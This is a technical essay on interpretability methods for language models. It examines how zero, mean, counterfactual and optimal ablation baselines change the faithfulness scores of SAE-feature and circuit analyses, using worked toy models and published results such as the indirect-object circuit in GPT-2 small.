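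With absorption, the model naturally represents "short" with the specific "short" feature on and the general "starts with S" feature off, even though the word starts with S. Mean ablation turns the general feature partly on, which adds to the S direction already included in the "short" feature. Copying only the "short" feature into a run on "snake", where the general feature is on, roughly doubles the usual amount of the S direction. Zeroing can't cause this doubling, but zeroing the general feature on "short" does nothing because it is already off, and zeroing the specific feature removes the word and its first letter together. Copying both features from the same input avoids all of these problems.

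In a related experiment on words that start with E, two features at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B had average estimated effects over 5,000 prompts about ten times as large as any other feature's. A small circuit would probably keep these two and mean-ablate the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different feature had the largest effect. The circuit would set that feature to its mean, which could leave little sign that the token starts with E.

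The feature directions don't fit absorption well, although it is an obvious explanation. A feature that had absorbed "starts with E" should point partly in the same direction as the main features. Among the failures, the top feature had a cosine above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of cases. Nearly a quarter of all the SAE's features exceed that threshold, as would about 22% of random directions in 2,304 dimensions. The features that take over may therefore help the model name the letter in some other way. The experiment ranked features by estimated effect and did not test whether restoring the missing feature repairs a circuit.

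### Copies in other layers and at other tokens

SAEs at neighbouring layers often have their own versions of the same feature. Suppose the plural feature is 10 at both layer 11 and layer 12 on "The teachers", and a circuit includes only the layer 11 version. The researcher keeps the layer 11 feature at 10 but replaces the layer 12 feature with 5 under mean ablation, or with 0 under zero ablation or when copying the value from "The teacher". The attention and MLP blocks between the two points then receive activations in which the plural feature is 10, while later blocks receive activations in which it is 5 or 0. On a natural input, the two versions would have roughly the same value.

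All the baselines can cause this disagreement, since it arises between the versions a researcher keeps and the ones they replace. Zero, mean and paired values at least match across the replaced versions, but drawing a separate random input for each layer can make those versions disagree with each other too. If the feature fires on half of the reference inputs, two replaced versions will disagree half the time. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping or ablating all versions of the feature together, provided they can identify them.

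Neighbouring layers can also depend on each other in the opposite way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers partly reverse what earlier layers have just written. A circuit that includes an earlier layer's contribution but not the later correction would leave the signal uncorrected.

Ablating a feature at one token can also create an inconsistent state if copies of its information remain at other tokens. The model may still work normally, but the measured effect of the ablation may be too small. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's persona, uses steering instead of ablation partly because of these copies.

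### An error term from a different state

Feature ablation keeps the clean input's error term, so copying the features of "The teachers" into the run on "The teacher" combines plural features with an error term from a singular prompt. This mismatch can matter because the error, unlike random noise, depends systematically on the input. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) show in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that about half of the error vector, and over 90% of its squared length, can be predicted linearly from the original activation vector.

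Every baseline that changes only the features causes this mismatch. Copying the error term along with all the features avoids it, but then the experiment no longer isolates a feature. Removing the error term isn't a good alternative either, because SAE reconstructions, which have no error term, differ from natural activations more than natural samples differ from each other. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a distance of 1.99 between reconstructions and natural activations for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 0.22 between two natural samples. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the distances were 6.91 and 2.60, respectively.

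The best-known evidence that feature combinations the model never produces matter comes from Marks and colleagues, whose agreement circuits collapsed when they removed the residual-stream error terms. This could mean that the error terms contain information the task needs, or that later layers can't process a state without them.

The AI Safety Camp team tried to distinguish between these explanations in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*. They used Gemma 2 2B and prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. At the last token, they set the residual-stream error terms to their means in every layer except the final two. They then restored the features with the largest estimated effects to their values on the clean prompt.

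| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top plural-subject feature at layer 18 | No improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | Up to 0.6 |
| The top 3 in each layer from 16 to 21 | About 1 |

The error terms were still ablated through layer 23, so if ablating them had made the model unable to process its own state, restoring a few features should not have been enough. The last layers evidently worked well once they received the right information about the subject. However, the restored values come from the clean prompt and already contain the result of earlier processing, so the experiment doesn't show what the error terms contributed before layer 16. The team also notes that the experiment may have repaired only one of several paths.

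As the team had expected, zeroing the error terms in a window of four consecutive layers did more damage than setting them to their means. Surprisingly, when they then restored features, faithfulness was higher with zeroed errors than with mean errors, and it reached 1.0 with the top 100 features in each of layers 16 to 19. This is possibly because averaged error terms mix singular and plural signals, which conflicts with the restored features.

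### Changes in length

Shortening an activation vector also amplifies its unchanged components when the model rescales, or normalises, the vector. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced a version of this step that divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, which is proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector from L to L′, each unchanged component is L/L′ times as large after normalisation as it would have been without the ablation.

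Normalization rarely matters much when only one feature is ablated. If a feature is orthogonal to the rest, removing its activation of 10 from a vector of length 100 leaves a length of about 99.5, so normalization scales up the other components by 0.5%. If a circuit test ablates enough features to leave a vector of length 20, the remaining components grow fivefold. Zero ablation often shortens the vector most, but mean ablation may also shorten it substantially, depending on how the many small means add up. Copying the values of all the ablated features from one natural input should keep the length closer to normal, though not exactly, because the copied and retained features may overlap differently.

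*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this rescaling can hide part of an ablation's effect. The experiment removed an attention head and held the output of every later component fixed, but let the normalisation factor change. The factor shrank, which amplified the remaining evidence for the correct token and recovered a significant part of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a surviving component's effect might grow only because the normalisation factor has shrunk.

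Researchers can test for this effect of rescaling by reusing the normalisation factors from the intact run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this when searching for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Its score for ranking known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.941 to 0.983 when the factors were fixed. The rescaling had not created the apparent backups, and it had made them slightly harder to distinguish from other heads.

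### How later layers respond

An unnatural state matters only if the later layers respond to it differently than to a natural one. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this with activation vectors built from SAE features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They started from a real vector near the beginning of GPT-2 small, moved it in small steps towards a target, and recorded where the vector after the last layer changed fastest.

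| Target | Average distance moved before the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation vector | 20.6 |
| Features matched for firing rate and for similarity to the strongest feature | 21.7 |
| Features matched for firing rate only | 24.8 |
| A random vector with the same mean and covariance as real ones | 26.2 |

The model responds sooner to movement towards real vectors, and a set of features with realistic activations and firing rates doesn't have the same effect unless their directions also fit together. (Part of the gap between the two kinds of feature mixture comes from the second kind being further from the starting point.)

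Real vectors are surrounded by plateaus, regions where a small change barely affects the output. These plateaus were less pronounced around even the better imitations. This could make circuit tests harsher than single-feature ablations, because a small edit to an otherwise natural vector may stay on the plateau, while the same edit to a vector with thousands of replaced features may not.

SAE reconstructions may have a similar problem. In an earlier experiment that Giglemiani and colleagues cite, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the output roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. They also cite a later study in which the reconstruction errors did not appear unusually harmful next to more realistic comparisons, so the result evidently depends heavily on the choice of random vector.

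More recent evidence comes mostly from steering, which usually involves larger edits than ablating one feature. Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a billion activation vectors and used it to move steered states back towards natural ones. Across 500 SAE features, this made the text more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), edits that followed the curved path of natural activations also produced more natural predictions than straight-line edits. These studies show that unnatural states can distort a model's output, but not how often they reverse the conclusion of an ablation.

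### Are the results artefacts?

A sceptic could argue that an ablation which puts the model in an impossible state shows only how the model behaves in such states. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare the problem to gene editing, which can activate a tumour suppressor and so favour cells in which that suppressor is defective. A researcher could mistake this side effect for the effect of the edited gene. In their small transformers, the effects of ablating attention heads on familiar inputs correlated only weakly with the effects on unfamiliar ones. This suggests caution in generalising from ablations, though the result concerns unusual inputs rather than unusual internal states.

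An intervention can measure a connection correctly even when it puts the model in an unnatural state. Suppose a later layer adds evidence for "are" in proportion to the plural feature, regardless of the singular feature's value. Turning on the plural feature while the singular one is active would then correctly measure a connection that the model also uses on natural inputs, even though the two features never fire together.

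Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from harmful ("pernicious") divergence. Divergence is harmless when it makes no difference to the computation a claim is about. In their example, copying a smaller positive value can create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the later layers respond only to whether the quantity is positive or negative. The same edit is harmless to a claim about which direction controls the output, but it might mislead someone studying an individual unit inside the later layers.

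Their example of harmful divergence is a network with three hidden units that classifies states as A or B. Each state has four coordinates.

- Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Class B has the states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The first two coordinates are never on together in the four natural states. Adding the average difference between the classes to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where both are half on and the last coordinate is negative. The third hidden unit subtracts the sum of the last two coordinates from the sum of the first two and outputs the result if it is positive. It outputs zero on every natural state, but here it outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the state as A. A researcher would see the expected change and might conclude that they had found how the network recognises A, although the network never uses that unit for natural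 examples of A.

Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if they move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network no longer classifies this state as A. This state is the exact average of the two A states, so an average of natural states can fail to behave like any of them. Mean ablation could have the same problem when its reference set contains mutually exclusive features.

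Testing an edit in only one context can also miss a hidden path. In an extended version of the network, the edited state still gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, C, when the value is between 0.75 and 1. Without the edit, the network would never produce C at those context values.

Grant and colleagues tested whether real methods cause divergence by comparing natural states with the results of mean-difference edits, SAE reconstructions and a version of DAS. All three methods produced states further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other. This confirms that divergence is common, but not that it is harmful. The SAE test used whole reconstructions, so it measures the effect of losing the error term more than the effect of editing a feature.

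Their proposed remedy changes how DAS learns its directions. For each swap, they average natural states that have the intended combination of values, such as the right country and the right continent. A training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, pulls the edited state towards that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate of the swaps.

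They also tried applying the penalty only to the directions that carry the relevant variables, using a small network trained on artificial data. The distance from natural states along those directions was 0.007, compared with 0.032 under ordinary DAS training, and the success rate stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on groups of classes they weren't trained on. Across these tests, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in success on the new classes.

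This is good evidence that reducing divergence can make an intervention more reliable, but the remedy doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless cases, and Grant and colleagues say it can't guarantee that hidden paths are removed. It is also hard to apply to SAE features, because DAS can learn new directions to lower the penalty, while an SAE's directions are already fixed when the ablation begins. A researcher who wants a more natural state must instead change the replacement values or edit related features together.

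## When does the choice of baseline change the verdict on a circuit?

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score under one baseline and a score of zero under another, even in a model with only three features. Suppose that feature T is active whenever a verb comes next, and that S and P mark singular and plural subjects. T is 1 on every prompt. S is 2 and P is 0 on singular prompts, and on plural prompts it is the other way round. The metric on singular prompts is

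m = T(S − P) − min(S, P)

The first term is the model's preference for the singular verb, which is present only when T is active. The second term lowers the metric when S and P are both active, which never happens on a natural prompt.

On a singular prompt, the full model has m(M) = 1 × (2 − 0) − 0 = 2. Each of the three features has a mean of 1 over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts. The paired plural prompt has T = 1, S = 0 and P = 2. The empty circuit therefore has m(∅) = 0 under zero ablation, 1 × (1 − 1) − 1 = −1 under mean ablation, and 1 × (0 − 2) − 0 = −2 under counterfactual patching. The table tests two circuits on singular prompts, {S, T}, which leaves out P, and {S, P}, which leaves out T.

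| Baseline | Circuit | T, S, P during the test | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | {S, T} | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | (2 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1 |
| Zero | {S, P} | 0, 2, 0 | 0 | (0 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0 |
| Mean | {S, T} | 1, 2, 1 | 0 | (0 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3 |
| Mean | {S, P} | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | (2 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1 |
| Counterfactual | {S, T} | 1, 2, 2 | −2 | (−2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0 |
| Counterfactual | {S, P} | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | (2 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 1 |

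The scores of {S, P} depend entirely on the value each baseline gives T. Zero ablation switches T off, while the other two baselines set it to 1, the value it already had. The scores of {S, T} depend on the value given to P. Zero ablation leaves P at 0, its natural value on a singular prompt, while the other two baselines turn it on.

Turning P on lowers the score because it counts as evidence for the plural verb and because it puts S and P on together, an unnatural combination that the second term of the metric penalizes. Without that term, {S, T} would score 1/2 under both mean ablation and counterfactual patching. The penalty reduces the score to 1/3 under mean ablation and to 0 under counterfactual patching. The reduction is smaller under mean ablation because the empty circuit also has S and P on together, so the penalty lowers m(C) and m(∅) equally and affects only the denominator.

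Testing only singular prompts also inflates the score of {S, T} under zero ablation, because P is inactive on those prompts anyway. If the test includes plural prompts, with S and P swapped in the first term of the metric, {S, T} scores 1/2 under zero ablation, 1/2 under mean ablation and 1/4 under counterfactual patching. A balanced test set therefore removes most of the disagreement about {S, T}, but {S, P} still scores 0 under zero ablation and 1 under the other two baselines.

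Under all three baselines, ablating S and P while keeping T brings the metric down to the empty-circuit level, so {S, P} has a perfect completeness score of 0. The choice of baseline changes only the verdict on whether S and P are enough on their own.

### A constant signal in a compiled model

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* describes a real counterpart of T in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a hand-written program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An attention head in the second layer uses one connection from the input only to tell positions apart. At a given position, this information is the same in every input, so resampling preserves it, while zeroing destroys it.

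An earlier study counted this connection as part of the true circuit and faulted three automatic search methods for missing it. But all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. The 2024 paper defined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. With these changes, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

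Nobody doubted what the algorithm was here, since the program was available to read. The disagreement was over whether working out the position is part of the task. The paper makes the same point about the sentences with Mary and John. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, while under mean ablation the circuit can leave this out because the mean values already supply it.

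### The indirect-object circuit

The same paper's retest of Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small provides the most detailed evidence that scores depend on the method. The original test mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The circuit retained 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. This score divides by the full model's preference without subtracting the empty circuit's. The retest changed one choice at a time.

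| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from single prompts with unrelated names instead of means | Lower |
| Ablate the excluded parts without distinguishing token positions | Lower |
| Take the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means that the excluded connections, taken together, pushed the output away from the right name. The 87% score suggests instead that the circuit is nearly complete.

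The effect of the reference set's size is probably the same effect as the difference between means and single values. If the n reference prompts are independent draws, replacing an activation with their average makes an average squared edit of

variance × (1 + 1/n)

When a feature's value is replaced by its mean over n prompts drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected squared change is (1 + 1/n) times the feature's variance. This is twice the variance for n = 1, which is the same as resampling, 1.14 times for n = 7, and 1.01 times for n = 100. A mean over a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them, which can skew the model's output. A rare sparse feature may not fire at all in a small reference set, in which case mean ablation is identical to zero ablation for that feature.

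Two other published circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. When the test ablated connections, this circuit did much better with means than with values from single prompts. The paper notes that its discoverers might have trusted it more or less if they had tested it differently.

The other circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. With every part at its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, which is chance for three sports. With values from a paired prompt about an athlete in a different sport, neither the model nor the circuit was ever right. This resembles {S, T} under counterfactual patching, where the ablated parts supply evidence for the wrong answer and the circuit can't outweigh it. The paper points out that the original study was only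 meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, so a poor score for the circuit doesn't refute that study.

These 2024 results concern attention heads and MLP blocks in small models. They show that a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is stated, but they don't measure how much the scores of SAE circuits would change with the method.

### Searching with one baseline and testing with another

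Researchers usually use the baseline twice, first to search for the circuit and then to test it. In the three-feature model, a search might rank each feature by how much the metric falls when only that feature is replaced with its baseline value.

| Baseline in the search | Fall for T | Fall for S | Fall for P | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 2 | 0 | {S, T} |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | {S, P} |
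| Counterfactual | 0 | 2 | 4 | {S, P} |

Each search returns the circuit that scores 1 under its own baseline. The circuit from the zero search scores 1/3 or 0 under the other two baselines. The other two searches return the same circuit, which scores 0 under zero ablation. A high score can therefore result simply from using the same baseline for the search and the test.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a 58-million-parameter model to edit strings, for example by reversing them, and learned a separate circuit for each of ten operations. Searches with zero and mean ablation selected notably different parts of the model. The zero-ablation circuits were less faithful overall, but the selections differed even where those circuits were highly faithful. The parts were single entries of the attention and MLP outputs, so the results may not carry over to sparse features.

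A benchmark comparison that Arora and colleagues reproduce for Llama 3.1 gives an idea of how much it matters when the search and the test use different baselines. The test replaces every excluded connection with its value on a paired input and measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. Over five tasks, the average distance was 0.08 for attribution patching with paired values, 0.15 for the same method with means, and 0.74 for random circuits. The search with means still found most of the important connections, though on one set of easy science questions its distance was 0.28 instead of 0.11.

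In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) report a case where changing the test reverses a comparison. They looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.2 3B uses to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text, and selected about 52 of 672. As a control, they used the same number of heads with relevance scores near zero. They tested both sets on Indonesian and four related languages. In the table, "kept" is the share of the model's accuracy that remains when only those heads are active, and "lost" is the share that disappears when only those heads are ablated. Both are averages over the five languages.

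| | Circuit | Near-zero heads |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, mean ablation | 91% | 62% |
| Kept, zero ablation | 64% | 70% |
| Lost, mean ablation | 30% | 6% |
| Lost, zero ablation | 16% | 6% |

Under zero ablation, the near-zero heads, which supposedly have nothing to do with sentiment, preserve more accuracy than the circuit. This reversal comes from one language, Buginese, on which the near-zero heads kept 93% and the circuit 59%. Without Buginese, the circuit would be ahead by about one percentage point. The score also includes correct guesses among the three labels, so heads can score high without doing anything useful.

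Even so, the circuit's lead of 29 points shrinks to almost nothing. This may be partly because Nur'aini and colleagues pruned the circuit using its mean-ablation scores, which gave it an advantage in the mean-ablation test. The "lost" rows are more consistent, because the circuit clearly matters more than the control under both baselines. As with {S, P}, the circuit matters under both baselines, but whether it is enough depends on the baseline.

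### SAE features and neurons on the agreement tasks

Some comparisons still hold when the baseline changes. Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons under mean ablation, using 300 pairs for the search and 40 for the test in each agreement task. They used Llama Scope SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, and allowed error terms in the circuits.

Circuits of MLP activations were only somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the scoring used paired prompts and integrated gradients, which average the slope over several intermediate points. RelP, a newer scoring method, removed this difference. It greatly improved the circuits of MLP activations, slightly improved those of SAEs for MLP outputs, and did not improve those of SAEs for the residual stream.

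Arora and colleagues then repeated the search without the paired prompts, scoring each part by its distance from zero instead of from its paired value, but still used means in the test. Even with integrated gradients, MLP activations needed considerably smaller circuits than any of the alternatives. So whether SAE features or neurons gave smaller circuits depended on the baseline used in the search. One possible reason, which they don't test, is that scores measured from zero give credit to features like T, which are active on every prompt. Including these features makes the circuit larger without improving its result in a mean-ablation test, which would have left them on anyway.

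Changing the baseline in the test had less effect. An appendix reports the same ranking when the circuits from the search without pairs are evaluated under zero ablation, with MLP activations the sparsest and RelP ahead of integrated gradients. This is useful evidence because the test uses SAE features and ablates nearly everything outside the circuit, where disagreement between baselines should be most likely. But MLP activations already had a large lead in that setting. The appendix does not cover the paired setting, where SAE features and neurons are nearly tied and a small shift could put either one ahead.

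### An attention head and an induction feature

A forum post from May 2026 describes a clear disagreement between zero and mean ablation. The experiment ablates an attention head and measures an SAE feature, so it doesn't test replacing the feature's own value. It also covers only layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The feature responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Such features interest researchers because of induction, the ability to continue a sequence like "A B … A" with "B". The author ran 2,000 artificial sequences of this form and ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

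| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

In the zero-ablation results, head 3 seems to drive the feature, but the mean-ablation results suggest that no single head does. The paper attributes the difference to zero ablation, since heads never output exactly zero during training and the model may react unpredictably when one does.

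A simpler explanation may be enough. The SAE reads the residual stream at the end of the same layer, and the head adds its output directly to that stream. If head 3's average output raises the feature's activation, zeroing the head lowers the activation even when the rest of the model behaves normally. Mean ablation keeps the average output, so it doesn't remove this contribution.

That would also make the mean-ablation result weaker evidence than it looks, because all 2,000 sequences contain a repetition. If head 3 detects repetitions, its signal is part of the mean, at least where the mean covers the repeated tokens. Mean ablation would then leave in place the signal that the experiment is meant to detect. Taking the mean over sequences without repetitions would better test whether head 3 drives the feature.

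Not every result in the post depends on the baseline. The activation of a second feature, which responds to words in parallel phrases, fell by about 30% when the author ablated head 6 with either method. The sizes of all these effects come from a single run, but the overall finding held when the author trained the SAE twice more from different starting points.

### Where zero and mean ablation agree

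Li and Subramani provide the broadest evidence that the baseline often doesn't matter. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, including arithmetic, logic and multiple-choice science questions. They then measured how much accuracy the model lost on each task when they ablated that task's circuit or another's. They used zero ablation for their main results, then repeated the experiments using the mean at each position over the task's altered prompts.

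| Parts and search method | Correlation of accuracy losses | Average necessity, zero | Average necessity, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, integrated gradients | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Each correlation covers 180 combinations of model, task and circuit. Necessity is the accuracy lost by ablating the circuit minus the accuracy lost by ablating a random set of the same size and composition, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The averages matter because the correlation could be high even if one baseline always did twice as much damage as the other. The main conclusion, that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks while circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not, holds with both baselines.

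This agreement is compatible with the results on GPT-2. Li and Subramani ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model, and Nur'aini and colleagues also got steady results from that experiment. Li and Subramani count right and wrong answers, so a change in the model's confidence has no effect unless it changes the top prediction. Some of their circuits also make up so much of the model that ablating them should cause severe damage with any baseline. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit from integrated gradients contains 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. The correlation is lower for neurons, where the circuits are a far smaller part of the model. In the two Llama models, the average necessity of the neuron circuits from RelP fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

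Their SAE experiment has no such check because it used only zeroing. They searched Gemma 2 2B by comparing paired prompts and scored only the features whose activations differed between the prompts, roughly 10,700 to 31,100 per example. The circuit for an example was the top 10% of its scored features, and the circuit for a task was the features that appeared in at least half of its examples. Zeroing these task circuits did about as much damage as zeroing the corresponding neuron circuits, although the feature circuits had about a tenth as many parts.

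The sentences about two people were an exception. Zeroing the 256 features that their circuits shared left accuracy at 1.00. Zeroing each example's own top 10% lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, and a drop of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

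The first half of this conclusion needs a qualification, because a feature that encoded only the template would not have received a score. The 256 features must therefore respond at least a little to the swapped names. If they are mostly constant across the task, mean ablation would probably also leave accuracy at 1.00, since it would change them less than zeroing does. The effect of copying their values from the paired prompt is harder to predict, because those values come from a sentence in which the other name is correct, and 256 small shifts toward that name could add up.

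### What separates stable from unstable verdicts

The gap between two baselines depends on how far apart their replacement values are and how strongly the model responds to the difference. If one baseline sets feature i to rᵢ and another sets it to sᵢ, then to a first approximation

m(C) with s − m(C) with r ≈ Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where the sum runs over the features outside the circuit. For zero and mean ablation, sᵢ − rᵢ is just the feature's mean. In the three-feature model the formula is exact. Moving P from 0 to 1 while S is 2 changes the metric at a rate of −2, so {S, T} falls from 2 to 0. Moving T from 0 to 1 changes it at a rate of +2, so {S, P} rises from 0 to 2.

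The sum is usually tiny for a single rare feature, but leaving out just one feature that is active throughout the task can change a circuit's score. Stability therefore depends more on the features a circuit leaves out than on those it contains.

A circuit test also adds up a very large number of terms. Suppose that 16,000 excluded features have a mean of 0.06 and that the metric changes by 0.001 per unit of each. If all the slopes have the same sign, the two baselines differ by 0.96. If the signs are random, the typical difference is below 0.01. The means alone therefore can't settle whether a circuit's score is safe. (The formula also fails where the model's response is far from linear, for example when a backup takes over.)

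The difference then has to be large enough to matter for the claim. If ablating a circuit removes most of a model's accuracy, the circuit will look important under almost any baseline, and a representation that needs far fewer parts than its rivals will probably still need fewer under another baseline. Smaller differences can change claims about a circuit's exact faithfulness, whether a particular feature belongs to it, or which of two closely matched circuits is better. Zero and mean ablation can also agree with each other while counterfactual patching disagrees, because only the paired values supply active evidence for the wrong answer. None of the comparisons of zero with mean ablation by Li and Subramani, Nur'aini and colleagues, or Arora and colleagues would detect this.

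## Is there a better replacement value, and how should results be reported?

Zero, the mean and a value from another input are all chosen without considering how they affect the model's predictions. In 2024, Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that harms those predictions least.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage, deletion and spoofing, and only deletion should count towards the component's importance. Deletion means the model loses information it needs about the input. Spoofing means the new value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training.

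They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead copies the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

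Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and M(x, a) its output when the component has the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where E averages over the task's inputs. The loss L is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. The loss that remains at a* is the component's importance.

No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than a*. For zero and the mean, this is true because both are constants and a* is defined as the constant with the lowest average loss. The expected loss of a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. If another input-independent replacement gives a higher loss than a*, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

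There is no formula for a* in general, so Li and Janson start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each token position. They tested the method on the sentences about Mary and John, ablating each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The counterfactual prompts had random names.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
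|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, most of the damage from zero, mean and resample ablation comes from spoofing. For the median component, counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same loss. The average loss is still about eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation, so a few components must account for most of that gap.

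Circuit tests gave the same ordering. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Lower loss alone doesn't make optimal ablation a better test, because the method directly minimises the loss being compared. Li and Janson also tune the constants and the circuit together, which gives the search more chances to find a combination that works by accident. They concede that the constants may activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely when the task is complex.

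A better argument for optimal ablation uses the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% lower than theirs. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits have losses 84–85% lower, which would mean that a very careful study had missed most of what matters.

Mueller and colleagues ran the main later test of optimal constants in 2025, using them to search for connections between components. Although they learned the constants in advance instead of together with the circuit, the method was still too slow for their larger models. On the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with paired values. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the distances were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07, in the same order.

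These tests favour paired values because the evaluation also used them. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a search ranked the true connections above the others. On that model, searches using means scored 0.78, those using optimal constants 0.77 and those using paired values 0.73, where 1 is perfect. There seems to be no published study that applies optimal ablation to SAE features.

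### The optimal constant for a rare feature

A small example suggests what would happen. Suppose the loss is the squared change in the output, and that on each input the output is linear in the feature, with slope g. Replacing the activation f with a then costs g²(a − f)², and the average cost is lowest at

a* = E[g²f] / E[g²]

This is a weighted mean of the activations, with more weight on inputs where the output is more sensitive to the feature. If the slope is unrelated to the activation, a* is the ordinary mean, as Li and Janson also show.

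The table applies the formula to the earlier feature that has an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

| Slope where active | Slope where silent | a* | Loss, zero | Loss, mean | Loss, a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 9 | 8.83 | 8.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.03 | 100 | 98.0 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the first two rows, optimal ablation adds little because zero and the mean are close to the best constant. In the third row, the best constant turns the feature half on at 99% of tokens. In the last row, it turns the feature fully on at every token without increasing the loss, so the feature appears to be useless.

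That verdict correctly answers Li and Janson's question. If changing the feature's value has no effect on the output wherever the feature is inactive, some other part of the model already determines when the feature matters, and the feature's own on-off signal adds nothing. But the verdict would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what the feature contributes when it fires. The same problem arises if the average covers only firing tokens, since the best constant is then the feature's usual active value. This relation between slope and activation also produces the covariance term in Guo and colleagues' formula.

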